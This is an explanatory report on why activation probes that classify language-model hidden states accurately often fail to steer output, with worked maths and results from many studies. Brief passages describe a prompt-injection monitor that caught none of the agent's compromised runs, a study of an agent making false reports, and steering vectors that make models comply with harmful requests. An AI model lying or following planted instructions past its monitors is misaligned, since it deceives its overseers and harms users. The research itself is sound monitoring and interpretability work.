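# Why accurate activation probes can fail as control signals for language models

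## What is an activation probe, and how can it steer a model's output?

An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing that text. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version for image-recognition networks in 2016. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell extended probing to truthfulness in language models in 2023, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

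Probes are now also used in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google uses with its Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they add very little to the cost of running a model, which has to compute its activations anyway. Checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double that cost.

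A monitor of this sort only flags problems. Some researchers also want to use probes to control the model's output. They reason that if a classifier can separate true statements from false ones inside the model, its output should help get the model to produce true ones. This sometimes works, but a probe that scores almost perfectly on stored data often controls the model poorly, for several unrelated reasons.

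### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one position after one layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation, and is written h below.

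After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A change to one hidden state can therefore alter the hidden states in later layers at the same position, then the choice of token, and through that token everything the model writes afterwards.

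### The linear probe

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and one constant:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. The weight vector w is also a direction in the space of hidden states, called the *probe direction*. Moving h along w raises p, while moving it at right angles to w does not change p.

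To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the language model on them and stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The last token is a common choice because the hidden state there can draw on all the text before it. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an example with the property and −log(1 − p) for one without it. This loss is large for confident mistakes. If the probe is meant to detect true statements, giving one p = 0.01 produces a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for p = 0.5. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights.

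Researchers judge a probe by how well it performs on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small Qwen model's code would pass its tests. The probe's input was the model's hidden state, a list of 2,560 numbers, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco used 444 programming tasks and held out a fifth of them in each of 50 random splits. The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains only a little of the result.

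When several examples come from the same question, they must all go in either the training data or the held-out data. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that earlier versions of the work had inflated results because they broke this rule.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

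Only the order of the scores matters here. Halve all five and the AUROC stays at 0.83, yet with a cut-off at 0.5 the probe would now class every statement as false. This is more than a textbook curiosity. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for AI agents that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92. At a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. (The test had too few such cases by Gao's own standard, which required 40.)

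### A truthfulness probe

The running example is a probe that estimates whether an answer is true. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built one for each of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with answers labelled true or false. They read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, at a layer slightly before the middle of the model, and computed the direction from a formula instead of fitting a logistic regression. The best directions reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 on held-out answers.

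That result is very good, but it doesn't establish that a "truthfulness probe" detects truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that earlier probes of this type failed even on negated sentences. Such a probe may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data.

### Three ways to act on the probe

A user might ask a model for the capital of Australia. Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is" and is likely to continue with "Sydney". A truthfulness probe could be used at any of three points in this process.

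**Adding the direction.** *Steering* means changing hidden states during generation, usually by adding a scaled direction:

h′ = h + αw

A toy hidden state with two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (0.4, 0.9). Then w·h + b = −0.6 and p is 0.35. Adding half of w to h gives h′ = (1.4, 0.4), which raises the sum to 1.9 and p to 0.87. Someone steering the model hopes that the later layers will process h′ as they would the hidden state of a true statement, and make "Canberra" more probable. The formula for p does not guarantee this, because the probe is not part of the later layers.

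Researchers can also steer with the *mean difference*, which is the average hidden state of examples with the property minus the average of those without it. Inference-time intervention (2023) popularized steering with truth-related directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along mean differences switched the models' verdicts between true and false in almost every case, with Qwen as the main exception. Switching verdicts in both directions shows that the vector changes the verdict, but not that it makes a model more accurate.

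Pushing harder nearly always changes more, including things nobody wanted to change. The *side effect* of an intervention is how much it alters the model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker measure it on neutral sentences by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without the intervention, p₀, and with it, p₁:

KL = Σ p₀(v) · log(p₀(v)/p₁(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v, and the side effect is the divergence averaged over the sentences. If only two tokens were possible and the push shifted their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.23. If the probabilities didn't change, it would be 0. Comparing two directions at an equal side effect prevents one from looking better only because it was pushed harder.

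A probe can steer output without changing the hidden states through *guided decoding*, which chooses tokens or whole continuations using an extra score alongside the model's own probabilities. One simple rule picks the token v with the highest value of log p(v) + β·s(v), where p(v) is the model's probability for v, s(v) is the probe's score for the text with v appended, and β sets the weight of that score. For example, if the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.40, and the probe scores them 0.2 and 0.8, then with β = 1 the totals are −0.40 and −0.12, so the rule picks "Canberra". With β = 0.5 the totals are −0.50 and −0.52, so it picks "Sydney".

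*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version, with a non-linear probe that predicts how much a candidate token's probability depends on a band of layers the team had linked to factual recall. The method lowers the scores of tokens with abnormally high values and raises the scores of those in a middle range. On TruthfulQA, the product of the truthful share and the informative share of answers rose from 44.4% to 48.5% for a Llama model. The truthful share fell from 62.9% to 62.0%, so the improvement came from more informative answers. Probes can also rank units larger than tokens. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) uses a logistic probe to rerank sampled values for the parameters of a software tool that the model is about to call.

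Software can also use the probe's score to decide when to intervene and how strongly. The intervention may be steering, a refusal to answer or a fresh attempt. In the Australian example, the software might let the model write "Sydney", detect that the probe's estimate of truth has dropped, delete the last few tokens and generate them again with steering switched on.

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, do almost exactly this, with probes that read the outputs of individual attention heads (components within a layer) instead of the full hidden state. If q is the average probability, over the selected heads, that the answer has gone astray, the strength of the push is

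r = α·q if q > β, and otherwise 0

where β is now a threshold. On TruthfulQA the method raised the product of truthful and informative shares from 66.5% to 80.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, against 76.1% for inference-time intervention, which steers all the time. Going back mattered a great deal. Without the step of deleting and regenerating ten tokens, the result fell to 62.1%, below the unsteered model.

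Other attempts at such a gate have had mixed results. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), steering a small model to decline unsolvable mathematics problems also made it decline many solvable ones. Steering only at tokens where a probe's probability exceeded 0.5 avoided most of this side effect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), gating did not reliably improve accuracy on medical questions. The probe's estimated chance of a correct answer was below one half at 93% of the tokens during generation, so the gate left steering on almost all the time.

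### What offline accuracy leaves open

*Offline accuracy* is a probe's performance on stored hidden states that its own score did not influence. A researcher can compute it, for example as an AUROC, without running the language model again. It therefore doesn't directly measure what happens when someone acts on the score, because that depends on how the rest of the model responds and which hidden states come next.

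In Kirin's experiments with a 2.6-billion-parameter model, a correctness probe worked better for selecting answers than for steering the model. When the model answered only the 70% of logic questions on which the probe scored highest, 92.6% of its answers were right, compared with 88.4% when simple features such as length and token probability were used for the selection. When the probe was used to choose among four finished answers, it picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance and 35 using simple features. Kirin then ran small tests of seven ways to choose a steering direction, including using the probe's own weight vector, and none consistently raised the success rate. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of false reports by an AI agent, steering with the directions that best detected lies did not reduce lying, but steering with a separate honesty direction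 cut the rate from 77% to 52%.

Several distinct causes can open this gap:

- The direction that best separates two classes may exploit anything that varies along with the label, while behaviour changes most along a different direction.
- A hidden state can contain information that the later layers hardly use when they compute the next token.
- Adding the probe direction raises the probe's score by construction, whatever happens to the text (in *RAPTOR* (2026), pushes sized to reach a target probability always reached it), and it can produce hidden states unlike any in the training data.
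- A probe trained on text from people, scripts or another model may misjudge the text that the controlled model writes itself.
- Picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those the probe overrates, and a score for finished answers is not a value function, the expected final score of a partial text if a given policy completes it.
- A controller that consults the probe at every step acts on hidden states that its own earlier pushes have altered, so one error can lead to the next.

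This report does not cover training a model's weights against a probe, a different feedback loop where the model itself adapts to the probe.

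## Why is the best direction for detecting a concept not the best for changing it?

A detector can gain from a measurement that carries no information about the thing it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrate this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* with two channels of a brain recording. One channel picks up the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only the signal, so the best linear detector has the weights (1, −1), which are equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal.

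These weights work poorly for changing the recording. Adding (1, −1) to the two readings raises the detector's output by 2, but half of that rise comes from lowering the heartbeat reading, which is unrelated to the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the detector's weights an *extraction filter*, and the way the signal appears across the channels its *activation pattern*. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

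The same can happen in a hidden state. Texts differ in topic, length and sentence structure as well as in truth, and all of these shift the hidden state. A truthfulness probe is more accurate if it subtracts the effects of the other differences, so some of its largest weights may reflect topic more than truth.

### Deriving the two directions

Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance. This matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies among examples of the same class, and how the numbers vary together. A probe with weights w gives each example the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes then differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have the variance wᵀΣw. The *Fisher discriminant* is the w that makes the gap as large as possible compared with the spread:

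J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, the derivative of J with respect to w is zero, which gives

Σw = [(wᵀΣw) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ

The fraction is only a number, and rescaling w does not change J. Up to scale, then, Σw = Δμ, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, projecting activations onto the direction from linear discriminant analysis gives the highest AUROC of any score, linear or not. With enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction for such classes.

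The derivation also leads back from the probe to the mean difference, since multiplying the probe's weights by Σ gives Δμ. Haufe and colleagues proved a more general version. For any linear filter w, the activation pattern is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the data with both classes pooled. Each entry of Σₕw is the covariance between one channel and the filter's output. For the Fisher discriminant, Sadeghi and Becker write this as

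Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π) · ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

where π is the share of positive examples. The bracket is again only a number, so the pattern of the best linear detector points along the mean difference.

Steering with Δμ makes sense if each hidden state is a class mean plus noise that does not depend on the class. Adding Δμ then turns the hidden state of a false statement into that of a true one without changing the noise. The probe direction Σ⁻¹Δμ points the same way only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is true, for example, when all the numbers in the hidden state vary equally and independently within a class. That example does not describe language models, whose hidden states vary thousands of times more in some directions than in others.

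Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel data that mixed a known pattern with a much stronger distractor and random noise. They trained logistic classifiers on 100 such datasets and compared the weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for ordinary weights, and 0.65 or 0.76 for two methods that penalise large weights. Multiplying by the covariance raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. However, if a filter lets noise through, the noise also appears in the computed pattern.

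*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction between classifier weights and patterns to concept directions in neural networks. In two-dimensional toy data, changing the orientation of the noise turned the classifier's weights away from the true concept direction, but the pattern still recovered that direction.

### A worked example

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, a class coordinate and a noise coordinate, and let

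Δμ = (1, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.09], [0.09, 0.01]]

The class coordinate averages 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The noise coordinate has the same average in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.1. Within each class, their covariance is 0.09, so their correlation is 0.09/(1 × 0.1) = 0.9. The noise coordinate is therefore nearly a scaled-down copy of the noise in the class coordinate.

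The determinant of Σ is 1 × 0.01 − 0.09² = 0.0019, and so

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0.01, −0.09) / 0.0019

The probe's direction is proportional to (1, −9), so it subtracts nine times the noise coordinate from the class coordinate. The gap between the class averages stays at 1, but the variance within a class falls from 1 to 1 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 0.19. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the gap grows from 1 to about 2.3, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

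The direction (1, −9) is a poor choice for steering because it lies about 84 degrees from the mean difference. A step of length 1 along it moves the class coordinate by only 0.11 and the noise coordinate by −0.99, ten times that coordinate's standard deviation. Yet this step raises the probe's score by 9.06, while an equally long step along the mean difference raises it by 1. Someone who watched only the score would wrongly conclude that the probe direction steers nine times better.

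There are compromises between the two directions. Adding a constant λ to each variance before inverting Σ weakens the noise cancelling, and for very large λ only the mean difference remains:

| λ | Direction | Angle to Δμ | AUROC | Shift of the class coordinate per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −9) | 84° | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | (1, −4.5) | 77° | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.82) | 39° | 0.78 | 0.77 |
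| very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | 1 |

The 84-degree angle depends on the units. If the model stored the noise coordinate as a number ten times as large, the best probe would be proportional to (1, −0.9). Its AUROC would still be 0.95, but the angle would be 42 degrees. Making a coordinate ten times as large divides the weight it needs by ten but multiplies a displacement along it by ten. A probe and a steering direction are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they respond to a change of units in opposite ways because a probe is a rule for computing a score and a steering direction is a movement.

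The example also assumes that the model's output depends only on the class coordinate. If the later layers computed the class coordinate minus nine times the noise coordinate, as the probe does, the probe direction would steer the model very well. We can't tell from the geometry what a real model's later layers compute, so we have to test it by experiment.

### Detection and steering in three language models

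Sadeghi and Becker ran that experiment with a whole family of directions:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

I is the identity matrix, so this is the same compromise as in the table above. Some λ is also necessary because a hidden state has several thousand numbers, and with fewer examples than that, the estimated Σ has no inverse. Hidden states differ in scale from model to model, so Sadeghi and Becker state λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per number, which is about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model.

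They computed 13 directions with λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, plus the mean difference, for two concepts. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. For each direction, they measured the AUROC on held-out texts and the effect of steering. The truthfulness effect is the change in the difference between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the best false answer. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". They compared all directions at steering strengths that had the same side effect on neutral sentences.

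In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, and it fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean difference, between 10τ and 316τ. The steering effects, as multiples of the effect of the mean difference, were:

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
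| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, and no direction in the family clearly beat it. For sentiment, the best probe, at 3τ in Llama and Qwen and at τ in Gemma, steered 99% to 111% as strongly as the mean difference. Directions between the best sentiment probe and the mean difference did better. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the strongest of these on half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half, its effect was 27% to 56% larger than that of the mean difference.

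Part of the sentiment result arose because the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. In a control experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had the probe read the steering prompt instead. The direction at λ = τ then steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, instead of 76% to 100%. The advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best directions for detection and steering were still in different parts of the family in all six combinations.

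The control experiment produced one opposite result. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference once the prompts matched. This was mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. How strongly a direction steers can thus depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

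Sadeghi and Becker used the worked example's assumption, that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour, to predict steering effects from the geometry. Near the probe end of the family, the cosine of the angle between the direction and Δμ is 0.25 to 0.46. The probe direction also has a weaker side effect per unit of length, so it can be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. Multiplying the two factors gives a predicted effect for truthfulness at λ = τ of 0.33 in Qwen, where the measured effect is 0.25, and 0.38 in Llama, where it is 0.21. The predicted curves correlate with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00 and correctly locate the best steering directions in every case. In Gemma the predictions are too low throughout (0.33 against 0.64 for truthfulness at τ), because Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that helps neither detection nor steering. The assumption is therefore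 a good first approximation, but parts of a push at right angles to Δμ sometimes affect behaviour too.

The separation between the best detection and steering directions appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond when the permitted side effect varied from a quarter to four times the original. The separation is less clear for a third concept, "unknown", which Sadeghi and Becker used in an abstention experiment. Their measure of steering is also limited, because the margin for the true answer can grow without changing which answer the model gives. They also computed their probes from a formula, whereas a logistic probe trained with little regularisation can point in a different direction when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

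Probe directions may also steer weakly because they are poorly estimated. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests steering vectors for making models comply with harmful requests, comparing those from the mean difference with those from linear discriminant analysis, which uses the covariance. The discriminant vectors steered less effectively, which the paper attributes to estimation error, because a reliable covariance matrix needs many more samples than a reliable mean. Poor estimates probably contribute, but they cannot fully explain Sadeghi and Becker's data, where the directions that steered weakly were excellent detectors on new texts.

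Probes and steering directions also behave differently when transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps from one model's hidden states to another's. Each map transfers steering directions from its input model to its output model, while its transpose transfers probes the opposite way, because a probe scores hidden states rather than shifting them. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC that the receiving model's own probe achieved. The transferred mean differences, used for steering, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 pairs.

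### How regression probes end up in quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a more extreme case, in which the best probe has practically no effect on the output. They studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. Their analysis splits the hidden state into principal components, the axes along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. On each axis the probe's weight is

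w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the target and the hidden state's position on the axis, σ² is the variance along the axis, and n is the number of examples. The constant λ sets the strength of ridge regression's penalty on large weights. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

Dividing by σ² can give a large weight to a low-variance axis that has no real relation to the target. In a finite sample, the covariance between such an axis and the target will not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Ordinary least squares turns this into a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, chance alone gives a weight of roughly 0.01 to an axis with σ = 1 and roughly 11 to an axis with σ = 0.001. A penalty prevents this because it keeps the denominator from falling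 below λ/n.

The covariance need not arise by chance. In the worked example above, one principal axis has a variance of 0.0019, about 535 times less than the other. The mean difference has a length of 1 and a component of only 0.09 along this low-variance axis, but dividing by the variance makes the axis account for almost all of the probe direction. For a target with two values, ridge regression produces exactly the directions that Sadeghi and Becker studied, with λ/n in place of their λ. Raising the penalty turns the probe from the Fisher discriminant towards the mean difference.

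Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two models. One was a small transformer with four layers, trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three unobserved states and emits symbols. Predicting the next symbol well requires the probability of each state given the symbols so far, and these probabilities were the probe's target. The correct output after any change to these probabilities can be calculated exactly. The other model was Llama-2-7B, where the target was a named person's birth year.

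To test a direction in Llama, the team took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's position along the direction with the second person's, then had the model complete a sentence saying the first person "was born in 19". If the model used the direction for birth years, its predicted decade would move towards the 1980s. The intervention error measures how far the output was from the correct one after the replacement. As a benchmark, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction from the results of such interventions, regardless of how well the direction predicts the target.

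| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
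| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe was the best at predicting the target but the worst at steering. Its intervention error in Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The team tried about a dozen penalties for the ridge probes, and the table reports the probes with the lowest intervention error. The team therefore used causal evidence to choose the penalty, but not to fit the weights.

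Almost all of the least-squares probe's weight was on axes that don't affect the output. In the small transformer, one axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight. In Llama, the weight was spread over many axes that might have had an effect in combination, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 axes with the largest weights. It found no direction that changed the output.

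Overfitting explains only part of this. In Llama, the least-squares probe did overfit. When trained on 80% of the examples, it had an error of 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, however, the least-squares probe had a held-out error of 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, and steering with it still had no effect on the output. The quiet directions in that model have a stable relation to the target, but the model does not use them. A lower error on new data therefore does not guarantee a better steering direction.

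The penalty can also be too strong. In Llama, the intervention error fell as the penalty grew, then rose again. This is probably because a very strong penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariances, and chance covariances are largest on the axes with the most variance. Llama's highest-variance axis has a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples, its typical chance covariance with birth year is about 1.8 by the formula above. That is close to the maximum of 2.0 that the best ridge direction, with a variance of 3.8, could reach even if it predicted birth year perfectly. The mean difference, which lies at the strong-penalty end of the family, has the same weakness.

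These results cover one language model and probes for continuous quantities, but most probes used in practice are logistic classifiers. Even the best ridge direction only halved the error in Llama.

### When the mean difference fails as well

The obvious remedy is to detect the concept with the probe and steer with the mean difference. This takes little compute, and in Sadeghi and Becker's main experiments it was seldom far from the best choice, but it also relies on assumptions.

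*WAQS* (2026) shows that the mean difference is the right steering vector for Gaussian classes when both have identity covariance, which gives them the same round shape. If their shapes differ, the right shift depends on where a hidden state starts, so adding the same vector to every negative example can leave many of them well outside the positive class.

Averaging a steering direction over many examples can also remove useful differences between them. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which it had to answer at once, and recorded which copies led to the right answer. Linear probes predicted this with an average AUROC of 0.84 in a Llama model. For steering, Mehrafarin and Konstas used class means instead of the probes' weights, for the reason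 Haufe and colleagues give. They built a separate direction for each question by subtracting half the mean of its failed states from the mean of its successful ones. This raised average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, but averaging the directions over all questions in a task brought accuracy back to 46%. The directions for individual questions are not a usable method, because building them requires the correct answers.

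In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) report the clearest failure. They trained transformers with about 25 million parameters to predict what happens next in small artificial worlds. One was the board game Othello. Another, which they call Rayworld, contains two discs that move in straight lines across a plane. An observer looks at the plane along 128 rays, and each frame lists the brightness each ray meets. The model receives only these frames, not the positions of the discs.

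Because a simulator generates these worlds, the researchers could check every intervention against the correct result. They changed the simulator's state, for example by moving one disc, and computed the next frame. Then they tried to make the same change inside the model and compared its prediction with that frame. Their Edit Index covers only the part of the output that should change, and runs from −1, when the prediction matches the world without the change, to +1, when it matches the changed world. A second measure, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output, with 0 for no improvement over leaving the model alone and 1 for a perfect match.

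| Method | Othello | Rayworld |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| Smallest push that gives a linear probe the target reading | +0.82 | −0.10 |
| Gradient steps on a non-linear probe | +0.83 | −0.16 |
| Hidden state computed from the target state | +0.81 | +0.59 |

Linear probes read the state well in both worlds, removing 97.5% of the error of a trivial guess in Othello and 87% in Rayworld. Steering through the probes worked in Othello but failed in Rayworld, even though it gave the linear probe in Rayworld exactly the intended reading.

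Brodjian and colleagues suspected that the difference between filters and patterns explained the probe's failure. They measured how the average hidden state shifts when a disc's position or velocity changes by one unit, and pushed along these shifts instead of the probe's weights. For a property with two values, this shift is the difference between the two mean hidden states. They tried every layer and many strengths, pushing at one layer or at all later ones. The best result was an Edit Index of −0.02 with an Edit Fidelity of 0.02, hardly better than the probe's.

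The model can represent the changed world, so the failure must have another cause. Running the model on a full history of the changed world and copying the resulting hidden state into the original run gave an Edit Index of +0.91. The bottom row of the table also supports this. In that test, a small network trained to compute hidden states from simulator states replaced the model's entire hidden state, and the prediction changed accordingly.

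The Rayworld model seems to shift its recent frames and refine them, layer by layer, into a picture of the next one. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that it never forms a representation of where the discs are. This would explain why the mean shift does not help. When a disc moves, some rays go dark and others light up. Which rays change depends on where the disc was and where it goes, so no fixed displacement per unit of position can describe the change. Consistent with this explanation, steering through probes improved when the researchers replaced exact positions with a few categories based on how a disc appears to the observer. With 5 rays and 14 categories, the two probe methods reached +0.51 and +0.60.

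They also changed the training to test the explanation. In a version with 8 rays, each frame showed the world from a different viewpoint, and the model had to fix its hidden state before it received the next viewpoint. A picture of one view is not enough for this task, so the training favors representing the positions themselves. The Edit Index for exact positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55 with the linear probe and from −0.07 to +0.42 with the non-linear one. The gain disappeared when the model could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

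Rayworld is far simpler than a language model's training data, and a disc's position is a different kind of quantity from the truth of a sentence. Still, no correction for covariance can remove the cause of the failure. The mean difference describes how hidden states differ between classes, but it steers the model only if the later layers respond to that difference.

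## Why can information be readable in a hidden state yet not affect the output?

A language model that works as an agent, for instance by clicking through a website, repeatedly chooses one action from a short list. Researchers can therefore compare a probe's ranking of the actions with the model's choice at the same moment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Represented but Not Used* for three open models: two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

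One of their environments was a grid of 25 cells, in which the model moved towards a goal one cell at a time. It saw only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. The value of a move was minus the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal on the map known so far. The other environment was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the model looks for a product that fits a written request and earns a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate the exact value of clicking on a product there, so the team estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each click and averaging the rewards.

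Linear probes then estimated these values from hidden states in the prompt, before the model had written anything. In 34.2% to 58.3% of grid states, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of states. In the shop, where the probe compared two products at a time, the probe was right and the model wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases, and the reverse happened in 8.3% to 12.7%. The gap was widest for the smaller Qwen model in the grid, where the probe was right in 98% of states and the model in 41%.

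The probe may have computed these values itself rather than reading them from the model. Luo and colleagues could also read the map from the hidden state, with all 25 cells correct in 72% to 80% of cases, and a probe might learn some path-finding from that. However, the probe also ranked the moves well where a known obstacle forced a detour. The length of a detour is not a linear function of the cells, so the model had probably done much of the computation. The evidence from the shop is weaker because its labels are noisy averages over 40 attempts, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in those labels.

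### Pushes learned from natural changes in hidden states

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models act on the values. They compared two ways of converting a desired change in the values, δv, into a shift in the hidden state.

The first follows the probe. In the grid, the probe's weights form a matrix W with one row for each of the four moves. The smallest push that changes the four readings by δv is

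d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δv

The second method, which they call Natural Value Transport, ignores the probe's weights when it chooses the direction. It starts from pairs of hidden states that differ for an ordinary reason. In the grid, the two prompts of a pair were identical except that one cell was an obstacle in one and free in the other. In the shop, a pair consisted of two products on the same page. For each pair i, the team recorded the difference in value Δvᵢ and the difference in hidden state Δhᵢ, then fitted a matrix B that minimises

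Σ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ balances the pairs and λ penalises large entries. The push is d = Bδv.

The probe predicts values from hidden states, and B does the reverse. When the value is a single number, as in the shop, B is proportional to the sum of the observed differences Δhᵢ, each weighted by wᵢΔvᵢ, so it is the counterpart of the mean difference for a continuous quantity. Haufe and colleagues drew the same contrast between filters and patterns for brain recordings.

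A learned push might do better only because it is longer, so the team added three control pushes of the same length. One pointed along the probe direction, one pointed in a random direction, and the third used a scrambled version of the learned map. For the grid, the team shuffled the pairing of values and hidden states before fitting B, and for the shop they shuffled the entries of the fitted vector. They measured each push by its *steering slope*, the change in the log-odds of the action the probe favoured, relative to the alternative, per unit of push strength.

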